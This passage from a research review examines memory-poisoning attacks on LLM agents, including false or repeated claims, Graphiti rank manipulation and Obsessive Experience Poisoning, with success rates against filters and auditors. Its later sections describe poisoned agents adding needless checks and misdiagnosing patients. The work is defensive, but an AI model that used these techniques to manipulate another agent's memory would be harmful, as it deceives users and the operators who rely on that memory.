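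A different storage format can preserve more doubt. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, expressing the same doubt either in labelled fields for certainty and source or in a bracketed remark. Claude Haiku 4.5 then compressed them together with other notes. With 25 words for eight notes, the results were:

| Form of the doubt | Claim kept with doubt | Claim kept as plain fact | Claim dropped |
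|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Bracketed remark | 21% | 28% | 52% |

Here the labels mostly changed how confidently a claim was worded in memory rather than whether it was kept. Across two tight word limits, they raised the share of claims kept with their doubt intact by about 15 percentage points on both Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with labels, Haiku kept the doubt in only 30% of cases. Models from the same family did the compression and most of the scoring, though scoring by hand and by a program that used no model showed an effect in the same direction.

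### What agents do with confident wording

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how the wording of a false memory affects decisions. One agent controlled access to files. Its memory gave a user named Alice administrator rights, although she was only allowed to view files. The other agent approved expenses, and its memory overstated the remaining budget. Either agent could also escalate a request to a person. Kwon put each version of the false claim directly into the prompt, which separated the effect of its wording from the behaviour of any memory product. Across five models, the agents wrongly approved these shares of requests:

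| Version of the false claim | Access agent | Budget agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 38% |
| Plain statement attributed to a user | 47–81% | 38% |
| Plain statement with a forged official source | 81% | 38% |
| "Probably" | 0–40% | 5–38% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0–40% | 3–38% |
| Recorded but never checked | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The 81% and 38% reflect the mix of requests in each test, because the agents approved every request that the false record would have justified. Naming a source made little difference to the error rate, except that attributing the claim to a user lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to 47% in the access test. Expressing doubt usually had more effect, but the effect varied by model and wording. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models in the access test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning often described the claim as unverified, but the model still granted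 access.

A false memory can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. All three models tested refused Alice's requests when she was an administrator but the memory stated flatly that she could only view files.

#### Whether the memory products remove the doubt

Kwon next planted five casual remarks about Alice's promotion in Mem0 and LangMem. Both products stored them as plain statements without recording who said them, while a control system that saved each message verbatim kept the speaker. Kwon describes this as turning tentative hearsay into confident fact, but none of the remarks contained a word such as "may" or "probably". Because there was no explicit doubt to remove, this test is weaker evidence for the change from "may be" to "is" than the abstract suggests.

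A smaller test did give Zep tentative remarks about 12 invented people. Zep stored claims introduced with "rumor has it" as plain facts in 11 cases, but never did so with "probably an admin". It also removed the speaker from an attributed claim in all 12 cases, although it kept the original message alongside the new fact.

When the extraction prompt asked for doubts and attributions to be kept, wrong approvals based on tentative hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident to begin with. Such a prompt would help with the clerk's remark about the limit, but not against an attacker who writes "the limit is 5,000", because that statement contains no doubt to preserve.

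The same kind of error can arise when a true statement goes out of date. Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem conversations about Alice, an administrator who later lost that role. The agent made no wrong approvals when the conversation mentioned the change, but when the change was left out, it wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon constructed the conversations and used only four per condition, so these figures do not estimate how often the error occurs in ordinary use.

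#### Uncertainty notes and a second source

An obvious remedy is to attach a note to a doubtful memory. Kwon tested this with a different set of requests, adding a note that nobody had verified the stored value. The rates of wrong approval, in percent, were:

| Model | Budget: no note | Budget: note | Access: no note | Access: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 6 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 19 | 77 | 33 |
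| Llama 3.1 70B | 66 | 34 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66 | 66 | 77 | 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66 | 63 | 77 | 77 |

The note had no effect on GPT-4o mini, even though the model had made no errors when the claim itself was described as recorded but never checked. Kwon's explanation is that models respond to doubt expressed within a claim but can ignore a label beside it. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in their exact wording and requests. If the explanation is right, labelled fields may help keep the doubt in memory without making the agent act on that doubt.

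A stronger instruction not to trust the memory, and to escalate any decision that depended on it, reduced errors to zero in all but one case. But it did so by making the agent escalate decisions instead of making them. With this instruction and a correct memory, the access agent still escalated every request. The purchasing assistant would similarly have to ask the manager about every invoice, however small.

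Kwon got better results by adding a staff directory that listed Alice's true role and telling the agent to check the memory against it. All three models tested then made every decision correctly, without escalating any. The directory was always right in this experiment, so the result only shows that a reliable second source helps. For example, a published payment policy could settle the question of the 5,000 limit, but another email from the same clerk could not.

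### What passing a write filter shows

Developers can also check memories before storing them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested such checks on 391 memories that two systems had written from conversations. The conversations supported 313 and contradicted or did not support the other 78. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepted 84.6% of those 78 when it was given only the passages that the memory system had cited. When it was given more of the conversation and checked each claim, relation and qualification separately, it accepted 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

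In both set-ups, the model kept about 90% of the supported memories. The more thorough check raised the share of supported memories only from 80% to about 83%. Across the three models tested, the checks admitted 59% to 89% of unsupported memories.

A false memory can combine true facts. For example, a conversation might establish that Halden changed banks in May and that the manager approved a payment to Halden that month, but not that the manager approved the change of bank. A second paper called *MemPoison* (2026), unrelated to the study of extractors, describes how several records can each look harmless and cause damage only when an agent recalls them together. A filter that examines records one at a time will miss this attack.

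Filters that look for attacks have similar gaps. In the MPBench tests, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to detect prompt injection, caught 84.4% of attacks with obvious signs but only 42.5% of those without them, while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. Dong et al. tested a general warning prompt against MINJA, and it caught 123 of 135 malicious queries about swapped patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 malicious queries.

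Even a perfect version of either filter would not establish that a claim is true. A support check compares a memory with what the agent has read, and an attack detector looks for signs of manipulation. If a fraudulent email states plainly that Halden's account ends in 73, the conversation fully supports the resulting note, which may contain nothing suspicious. A genuine email about a new account would produce the same kind of note and be equally likely to pass, so passing gives the assistant no reason to believe either note.

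## When repeated statements are counted as evidence

Suppose the purchasing assistant receives a second email saying that Halden Paper's account ends in 73, and then a third. Three messages are better evidence than one if the three writers learned of the change separately. If one person wrote all three, or if two writers only passed on what the first had told them, the later messages repeat the claim without adding independent evidence. A memory system that only counts messages will treat both situations the same way.

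### What five reports are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that before any email arrives, the probability that Halden has moved to account 73 is 10%, or odds of 1:9. Suppose also that a report of the change is three times as likely if the change is real as if it is not. This factor of three is the report's likelihood ratio, and each new report multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

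After one report, the odds are 1:9 × 3, or 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by three five times:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{9} = 27$$

The odds are now 27:1, and the probability is about 96%. Copies behave differently. Once the first report exists, somebody can copy it just as easily whether or not Halden has changed banks, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1:

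$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 1^4 = \frac{1}{3}$$

Five copies of one report therefore leave the odds at 1:3 and the probability at 25%. An assistant that counts the copies as independent reports will treat a claim that is probably false as almost certain.

A further report independently corroborates a claim if it meets two conditions. It must be more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Whether the claim is true or false, the report's appearance must also not depend on the earlier reports. A letter from Halden's bank could meet both conditions even if it used the same words as the email. Five emails from one fraudster fail the second condition even if their wording and signatures differ, because a single plan produced all five.

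Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the limiting case a formal definition. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. If $\Theta$ is the truth in question, $R$ is the set of reports already received and $Z$ is a new report, then $Z$ is an epistemic Sybil when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, so the equation means that anyone who already has $R$ learns nothing about $\Theta$ from $Z$. The definition does not mention wording or authorship.

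Bara also proves that whether reports are independent cannot be determined from their text alone. For example, suppose two reports, each correct 70% of the time, both answer yes to a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. The probability that yes is correct is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 84.5% if it is independent. Because the text is the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the text must give the same probability for both, which will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

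### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Most related reports fall between these extremes. Two clerks who read the same letter from Halden share any mistake in it, but the second may catch a digit that the first misread. Bara measured this intermediate case in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model.

Each test used a fictional company with a true revenue figure and a memo whose figures differed somewhat from the truth. The memo gave the revenue of three business segments, two of them indirectly, and the model had to work out the total. Bara then pooled the model's reports in two ways. One method treated each report as if it came from a separate memo, while the other accounted for the reports all coming from the same memo. Each method produced a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time.

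Across 300 companies, the first method's range contained the truth 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the range became much narrower but not much more accurate. The second method's range contained the truth 85.0% to 94.0% of the time. Bara then held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the first method's range contained the truth 40.0% of the time and the second's 86.0%. With 16 separate memos, both did so 92.7% of the time. The first method therefore failed because it treated related reports as independent, not because there were many reports.

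A standard formula gives the number of independent reports that $m$ related ones are worth:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the share of each report's error that it shares with the others. Every report counts in full when $\rho = 0$, and all of them together count as one when $\rho = 1$. If the reports share only the memo's own error, Bara's estimates give a $\rho$ of 0.33, and 32 reports count as 2.8 independent ones. But the model also tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. Including these raises $\rho$ to about 0.81, so the 32 reports count as only 1.2. Bara added this correction after the simpler version failed. With it, the range contained the truth in 94.0% to 95.3% of cases.

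*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes the same discount for sources with a common origin, but does not fit $\rho$ or test the rule for grouping sources. Bara shows that the formula is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations.

This experiment used reports that agents had just written, not memories they had stored and later retrieved, and it tested one small model on one kind of synthetic document. It shows what happens when a program pools related reports as if they were independent. Whether repetition has a similar effect in an agent's memory depends on how the memory software handles each restatement.

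### Four effects on an agent's memory

Restating a claim can give it another chance to be written to memory and can raise its mention count or confidence score. The repeated statements can also take up more of the search results and make the claim more persuasive to the model that reads those results.

How much an attacker gains from repeating a false statement depends on how often the first attempt fails. In the sleeper memory study by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories meant to change its responses in conversation, so further attempts would have added almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, so further attempts might have added more there. However, a model that rejects a text once is likely to reject a similar one. MPBench's results for the attack that repeats a claim do not show how often a single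 statement would have succeeded, so they cannot be used to measure how much repetition adds.

An experiment on mention counts in Graphiti, described below, shows directly that repeated submissions can change which memories an agent retrieves. Some other systems calculate a trust score from repeated confirmations, for instance with a Beta distribution, and restatements could raise those scores too.

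If a search returns ten records and six are versions of the claim about account 73, only four places remain for everything else. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses six planted passages for this reason. It concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from a searchable document collection. Agent memories often use the same kind of search, so the effect should carry over to them unless the software merges the versions into one record. This is an inference from document search.

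A claim may not need repetition to persuade a model. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams of six agents wrote to a shared memory, and another model then had to answer questions from that memory alone. When the memory held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. Making a false claim more persuasive can therefore have much effect only when the memory also holds a competing record, such as the account number that somebody confirmed by phone.

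### How repetition sways the reading model

The best evidence on competing records comes from outside agent memory. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about people, buildings and other subjects. The tables disagreed on one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two. The subjects were fictional, so the models could not rely on facts from their training.

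When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally preferred the government's value. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' average preference moved:

| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
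| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

In both cases with a repeated table, all 13 models came to prefer the social media value. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as a table from a second user, although it added no new source. When two users supported the value but the table appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's value. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources.

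A memory system could keep a single record of Halden's account and list everyone who had confirmed it. That would remove most of the advantage of repeating the claim, but the model might then give too little weight to a genuine second source. The experiment cannot show how large this problem is, because two unknown social media users may deserve little weight against a government agency.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preferences. Combining a prompt about credibility with additional training, in which Gemma 3 4B learned to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, worked better. The effect of repetition on choices between government and social media sources fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

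The models in this study had to pick one of two values without writing out any reasoning. A purchasing assistant has other options, such as asking the manager which account is correct. The results support the idea that repetition makes a stored claim more persuasive, but they do not measure how often repetition would change an agent's action.

### True facts that displace the needed one

The most direct test of repetition in agent memory uses Graphiti's optional ranking by mentions. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, as part of a larger study of how one writer can influence what another writer's agent retrieves through a shared graph.

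For this ranking, Graphiti first searches by keyword and meaning to collect candidate facts, then keeps the ten mentioned in the most episodes. An episode is a piece of input, such as a turn in a conversation. If somebody submits an exact copy of a stored fact, Graphiti merges the copy into the original and adds one to the original's mention count.

An invented example shows how this can hide a fact. Suppose the account number that Halden confirmed by phone ranks eighth, with three mentions. The next five places hold other true facts about Halden, such as its delivery day, with two mentions each. An attacker resubmits each of these five twice, which brings them to four mentions each. All five move above the account number, which falls to thirteenth place. The assistant reads only the first ten facts, so it no longer reads the account number.

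The researchers used nine conversations from LoCoMo, a set of long two-person conversations with questions about their content. They treated one speaker as the victim and gave the other access to the same memory. The other speaker resubmitted facts the victim had already supplied, a median of five per question. They tested only the 162 of 430 questions for which ten resubmissions were enough by their criterion.

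On these questions, the attack pushed the needed fact out of the top ten 83% of the time. Resubmitting facts from outside the candidate pool the same number of times did so 3% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the model that read the results, had answered 66 of the 162 questions correctly before the attack. After the attack, it got 70% of those 66 wrong, compared with 2% after harmless writes. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, had answered 67 correctly and got 72% of them wrong after the attack, but none after harmless writes.

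The researchers measured the 70% figure only on questions they had selected as open to a small attack. It amounts to about 46 lost answers, or 11% of the original 430 questions. They also counted an answer as lost if it no longer matched the correct one, which would probably include the model admitting that it did not know. For the purchasing assistant, failing to find an account number would be less serious than paying the wrong account.

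The repeated facts were true and came from the victim. They did harm by displacing another true fact that was needed to answer the question. A filter that looks for false statements, hostile instructions or untrusted authors would find nothing wrong with any record the model read. The model would not see any repeated text either, because Graphiti had merged the copies. Repetition still had an effect, because the software ranked a fact higher for each duplicate.

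Fei and colleagues repaired the ranking with a rule: when the victim's agent searches, a mention counts only if the victim or the fact's original writer made it. With this rule, the attack spoiled only one of the 66 answers, and the rule did no harm when there was no attack. It would stop a supplier from raising the rank of the firm's own notes by resubmitting them.

The rule would also ignore confirmation from an honest outsider. If the manager recorded Halden's account number and the bank later confirmed it separately, the bank's confirmation would not raise the fact's rank in the firm's searches. The test without an attack does not show whether this matters, because it measured the model's ability to find answers without testing whether it could judge how well supported they were.

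### Records that cooperate without being copies

An attacker can also plant several records with different content. *MemIncept*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, describes an attack in which a user sends ordinary-looking requests and the agent stores records of them. No single record has to contain the harmful conclusion. The method selects requests that together lead the agent towards the attacker's outcome and are close enough in meaning to a future victim's request for the agent to retrieve their records.

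In a hypothetical example, the purchasing assistant has one record that Halden moved to a new bank in spring, another that the firm registered one new supplier account that spring, and a third that the new account ends in 73. The assistant could combine these records and pay the account ending in 73, although none of them shows that it belongs to Halden.

The researchers found that such sets worked significantly better than single-record attacks, and about as well as openly malicious ones, while remaining hard for automated filters and people to detect. This is direct evidence that several planted records can influence an agent more than one can, but it does not show whether the gain comes from filling more of the search results or from persuading the model that reads them.

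The three invented records each make a different claim rather than restating one, so removing duplicates would leave all three in place. A rule that counts the sources for each claim would find only one per claim and detect no suspicious repetition. A reviewer would have to examine the records together and notice that the same user had caused all of them.

### Removing duplicates and counting sources

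Two obvious defences against restatement are to keep only one copy of each claim and to give each source one vote. The table shows how many votes simple versions of these rules would give to account 73 in four invented situations:

| What the assistant receives | Independent reports | Votes if identical text counts once | Votes if each sender counts once | Votes if each recorded origin counts once |
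|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sender makes the claim in three wordings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three colleagues summarise the same email in their own words | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| An attacker writes three different emails from three addresses | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Halden's director, bank and auditor separately confirm the number, and the extractor stores the same sentence each time | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Comparing texts gives the wrong number in every row. Counting origins gives the wrong number only when the attacker hides that the messages share an author, but it requires the memory to record where each claim began.

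#### Paraphrases

A stricter check could look for similar rather than identical wording. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* tested a filter that treats passages as duplicates if they share at least 60% of their distinct words. The filter caught every group of nearly identical passages but none of the groups with varied wording. Filters that used embeddings to compare meaning had no setting that separated the groups as well.

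Bara tested a filter of this second kind on 200 fictional companies, each with four reports that came either from one memo or from four. A program then replaced the explanation attached to each report, so that the wording could vary while the estimates and underlying evidence stayed the same. The average number of sources the filter inferred rose by 1.43 when the wording varied, but by 0.04 when the true number of sources increased from one to four, a difference that could be due to chance.

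Changing the filter's threshold did not help. At every setting, the filter either merged at least 84.6% of report pairs with different sources but similar wording, or separated at least 84.6% of pairs with the same source but different wording. Bara chose the wordings to create this conflict, so the result does not show how often the filter would fail on ordinary text.

#### Shared origins

Counting how many agents agree is unreliable when they have all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read a common feed and reported their conclusions. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when the system took a majority vote or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusions. The agents could offer different explanations that all relied on the same unverified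 connection between facts. The paper suggests that summaries should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

A system that records where its memories came from still needs a way to turn those records into weights. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) criticises existing methods because they remove records that look alike or share a recorded source but don't estimate how many independent sources remain. This number is hard to estimate because sources can be partly independent, as with the two clerks who read the same letter, whose reports together count as more than one independent report but less than two.

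#### Several identities

An attacker can avoid a limit of one vote per source by appearing as several sources. One response is to look for sources that behave alike. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes three ways to find groups of dependent agents and give each group about one vote. The first groups agents that use the same model family, the second groups those that often give the same answers, and the third groups those that make the same mistakes.

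The third method fails when the dependent group is the majority, although it seems the most principled because independent agents have little reason to make identical errors. It uses the votes to determine which answers are errors, so the system treats that group's answers as correct. The group's members then appear to make no errors and keep all their votes. The other two methods avoided this failure. However, grouping by agreement would reduce the votes of honest sources such as Halden's bank and Halden's auditor, which will agree about most accounts because both are usually right.

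Grouping reports by known origin is also incomplete because, as Bara notes, two reports with no recorded source in common can still depend on one that nobody recorded. If the system gives more weight to independent reports, an attacker gains by concealing a common origin.

#### Honest confirmation

A rule strict enough to resist copies can exclude much of what an agent ought to know. Li and colleagues measured this in their shared memory by applying different rules to each claim before the other agents could read it. They used four models, including Claude Opus 5, in 100 test configurations each. The ranges below cover the four models:

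| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| At least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% |
| Two separate sources support it after near-duplicates are merged | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it and none contradicts it | 12–16% | 13–48% |

The rule that required two separate sources rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones with every model, probably in part because many true claims in these tests had only one source. Under this rule, the final model answered correctly in only 13% to 17% of cases where a true claim had been available, compared with 58% to 65% under the rule based on source type. The source-type rule depends on accurate source labels. No practical rule in the study consistently stopped false claims across exact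 copies, paraphrases and paraphrases that claimed an authoritative source.

The researchers also tried Mem0's procedure for handling duplicates. It absorbed 67% of the admitted claims with one model and 86% with another, mostly by merging false claims into false beliefs already in memory. The share of configurations that ended with a false belief in memory barely changed, at 50% to 62% with the procedure and 50% to 63% without it. The procedure made the memory smaller but left one copy of each false belief, which was usually enough to mislead the model.

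Kwon concludes from the experiments on confident wording that no single memory should be enough to decide an action. If the purchasing assistant needs a second source before it pays a new account, it can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing that source itself, for example by having someone call Halden on a number the firm recorded before the first email arrived.

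## How high-salience episodes become general rules

The purchasing assistant receives an email about another firm that paid an invoice without phoning the supplier first, lost 40,000 to a fraudster and closed a month later. The email shows how bad such an event can be (its severity), but a single story is almost no guide to how likely it is (its probability), since people rarely write in about invoices that went through without trouble. The story's relevance is how much it bears on the current task, and its importance is the score the memory system gives it.

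Salience is how important or striking an episode appears to the system, and it tends to blur these differences. A model that rates importance is likely to score the story highly for its severe outcome alone. *PsychoAgent* (2026), which presents an emotion-aware memory design, similarly observes that relevance and emotional significance are often compressed into one importance score. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) lists raising the salience of misleading records as a form of memory manipulation, alongside inserting false memories and overwriting correct ones.

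### An alarming memory in the ranking

Suppose the assistant is processing a routine invoice from Halden Paper, and its memory adds relevance, importance and recency with equal weights. With invented numbers, two of its records might score as follows:

| Memory | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Halden's invoices against the delivery notes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
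| A firm paid an invoice without phoning first and lost 40,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The ordinary note scores 0.2 higher on relevance and 0.4 higher on recency, but the story ranks first because it scores 0.8 higher on importance. It would still rank first with any importance score above 0.8. None of the three scores measures how often such payments go wrong.

A different scoring rule can still rank the alarming story above the ordinary note. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a rule that multiplies similarity by an importance weight between 0 and 1, so a story with no bearing on the task scores close to zero, however alarming it is. But with the numbers above, the ordinary note would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the story 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, giving the story a larger lead than before.

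The system in *PsychoAgent* first selects relevant memories, then reorders them by salience. A relevance cut-off of 0.7 would exclude the story, but a cut-off of 0.5 would admit it, and its salience would probably put it first. The relevance filter protects against alarming stories about unrelated matters, but an attacker who wants to influence payments will write a story that is relevant to payments. According to the paper, the method will probably fail when salience is noisy or biased.

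### From one episode to a rule

A stored story affects only the tasks for which it ranks high enough to be retrieved. It can have a wider effect through reflection, when a model draws general lessons from recent episodes. The assistant might turn the email into the rule "Always phone the supplier before paying an invoice". That rule is relevant to every payment, and its wording no longer shows that it came from one email about another firm.

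Events rated as more important also trigger reflection sooner. In the village of *Generative Agents*, passing the threshold for reflection takes 16 events rated 10 or 76 events rated 2.

Agents also write bad rules when nobody is attacking them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that repeatedly condensed records of past tasks into a written memory. The rewriting dropped useful details and introduced spurious rules. Performance rose briefly or levelled off, then declined, sometimes below that of the same agents without memory. An attacker can therefore exploit a process that already tends to produce bad rules.

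### Obsessive Experience Poisoning

*OEP* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) presents an attack on reflection called Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user who can submit conversations but cannot edit the memory or the system prompt. The attack assumes that the agent learns from these conversations and applies those lessons in later, independent sessions.

Each submitted case combines an unusual task, a solution that is correct for that task, and a severe but plausible harm that would supposedly follow from acting differently. The formal definition sets two conditions on the solution:

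$$O(t_e, s_e) = \text{True}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}[S(t, m_e)] < \epsilon$$

Here $t_e$ is the unusual task, $s_e$ is its solution, and $O$ checks that the solution is correct. $S(t, m_e)$ is 1 if the same method $m_e$ works on an ordinary task $t$, and 0 otherwise. The method must solve the unusual task but have an average success rate below a small number $\epsilon$ on ordinary tasks.

In one set of cases, the attacker supplies only stories about travel. In one story, an agent books a flight to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the user. In another, an agent books a ski cabin, and a blizzard traps the user on the way. From these stories, the victim's agent writes a rule that it must check the forecast before booking any travel. When somebody later asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting in Chicago, the agent calls a weather service before it looks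 for flights.

A set of medical cases leads the agent to the rule that it must prioritise the diagnosis with the most severe potential consequences. The agent then sees a patient whose symptoms fit both chikungunya and dengue fever, but whose joint pain makes chikungunya more likely. It cites the rule in its written reasoning and chooses dengue because dengue is more dangerous.

These examples do not fully match the formal definition. In the travel cases, the submitted solution is the normal way to book, followed by a claim that it failed. One medical case gives Crohn's disease as the solution for a patient with ulcerative colitis, then corrects the mistake when describing the harm. In each domain, eight of the ten cases describe failures rather than correct solutions, and only two show the unusual method succeeding.

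#### The utility argument

Wang and colleagues explain the attack through expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = P(\text{success})\,U(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,U(\text{failure})$$

Suppose that paying an invoice without phoning first succeeds 99% of the time. If success is worth 10 and failure −10, the expected utility is 9.8. Phoning first always works but takes time, so it is worth 8, and the assistant should pay without phoning. If a story changes the value of failure to −1,000, the expected utility of paying without phoning falls to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. Phoning is now the better choice, even though failure is no more likely than before.

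An appendix extends this into a score for each rule the agent might write, with higher-scoring rules more likely to be adopted. The score rises with the rule's support among the cases under review, the severity of the harm and the agent's trust in its own summaries, and falls with the rule's complexity.

The appendix offers all of this as a model of the process "rather than providing a proof of agent cognition". The researchers did not estimate the weights in this model or measure any agent's utilities. They observed the rules that agents wrote, the agents' later answers and tool calls, and their written reasoning. These observations do not establish the main text's suggestion that the agents are averse to losses.

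A simpler explanation that also fits is that the agent was just following instructions. The reflection prompt called the cases "incident records" and asked for the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. The prompt for later tasks told the agent to review that principle and use it when it seemed relevant.

### Losses in accuracy and added costs

The researchers tested OEP on 350 school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required tools. They used GPT-4o in a simple agent and in one built with the LangChain framework, and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw. Each agent worked without memory, with normal learning from experience, and after learning from the attacker's ten cases. Accuracy, in percent, was:

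| Task | Agent | No memory | Normal learning | After OEP | Loss compared with normal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Simple, GPT-4o | 82.57 | 91.43 | 40.29 | 51.14 |
| Mathematics | LangChain, GPT-4o | 90.57 | 92.86 | 38.57 | 54.29 |
| Mathematics | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 96.00 | 98.86 | 28.57 | 70.29 |
| Medicine | Simple, GPT-4o | 84.29 | 87.14 | 42.86 | 44.28 |
| Medicine | LangChain, GPT-4o | 83.71 | 85.71 | 44.86 | 40.85 |
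| Medicine | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 91.71 | 93.14 | 69.43 | 23.71 |
| Tools | Simple, GPT-4o | 93.86 | 98.25 | 86.84 | 11.41 |
| Tools | LangChain, GPT-4o | 92.98 | 99.12 | 87.72 | 11.40 |
| Tools | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 98.25 | 100.00 | 96.49 | 3.51 |

The attack on tool use was mainly meant to raise costs. Each agent had previously needed between 1.16 and 1.31 steps per request, and the attack added about 1.7 or 1.8 steps compared with normal learning. The number of tokens, the units of text that users of commercial models pay for, rose by 47% to 85%.

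A tool attack counted as successful if it caused extra steps, even useful ones, which makes the tool results harder to interpret. For example, a hurricane would ground a flight even if the meeting were indoors, so the extra weather check might be worth the small amount of extra work.

The effect was also small when the attacker's cases made up a small share of the batch the agent was reflecting on, and greatest when they filled it. A few disaster stories would probably influence a purchasing assistant less if it reviewed them alongside hundreds of routine invoices. But a rule could last once an agent had adopted it. The attack still affected about 72% of tool tasks after 50 further harmless queries.

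### Whether severity causes the effect

To find out which part of a case matters, Wang and colleagues removed the consequence, and then the solution as well. The ranges cover the three types of task:

| Content of each case | Harmful rule written | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 6.3–12.3% | 5.3–8.9% |
| Task and solution | 14.9–21.9% | 10.3–17.5% |
| Task, solution and severe consequence | 68.3–85.1% | 52.0–71.9% |

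The consequence clearly makes a large difference, but the experiment does not show that its severity is the reason. In the published examples, the consequence also explains what went wrong and what the agent should have done, so it gives the agent much more information about the rule the attacker wants. The study does not include a version with the same explanation and only a mild consequence, which would separate the two effects.

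The attack does not require reflection either. When agents read the cases without first writing a lesson from them, it still affected 34.3% to 64.9% of later tasks. Writing the lesson raised that share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

A later study, *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker effects when it adapted OEP to two systems that turn experience into reusable skills. Across six combinations of system and task, OEP succeeded between 0% and 20.5% of the time. However, the comparison allowed only verified successful experiences, whereas most of the original OEP cases described failures. The low rates show that OEP works better on some kinds of learning agent than on others, but they do not contradict the original results.

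Zhang and colleagues also induced overly general skills with their own attack, which relied on successful experiences rather than a story of disaster. Its success rates ranged from 17.9% to 95.7%. Severe consequences are therefore not the only way to make an agent generalise too far.

#### An auditor that looks for bad rules

With no defence, OEP affected 59.1% of answers on the mathematics problems, MINJA affected 68.9%, and a direct prompt injection affected 97.7%. A filter for malicious prompts stopped nearly all direct injections but hardly changed the result for OEP.

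The researchers then had a language model audit both the user's input and the stored memories. This reduced the success rates of the four other attacks they tested to between 3.7% and 14.9%, but OEP still affected 40.3% of answers. The auditor missed many examples of OEP even though its instructions explicitly mentioned rules for unusual cases that are presented as general principles. The study doesn't report how often the auditor rejected legitimate lessons.

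### Stronger agents are not always more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable agents may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and draw lessons more readily. A comparison of five models gives this some support. The attack affected about 30% of tasks in each domain with GPT-4o-mini, but 52.0% to 71.9% with GPT-4o, and the other three models were much closer to GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the harmful rule less often. It may have been more resistant because it learns less from experience overall, including useful lessons, but this is a guess because the comparison included only one clearly weaker model.

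GPT-5.4 was not consistently more or less vulnerable than GPT-4o. It lost 70 points in mathematics, compared with 51 and 54 for the GPT-4o agents, but 24 in medicine, compared with 41 and 44. Its accuracy on tool tasks fell by 3.5 points, compared with 11.4. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 did worse on tool tasks only in the number of steps it added, 1.77 compared with 1.67 and 1.69 for the GPT-4o agents, although the researchers call it more vulnerable on those tasks as well.

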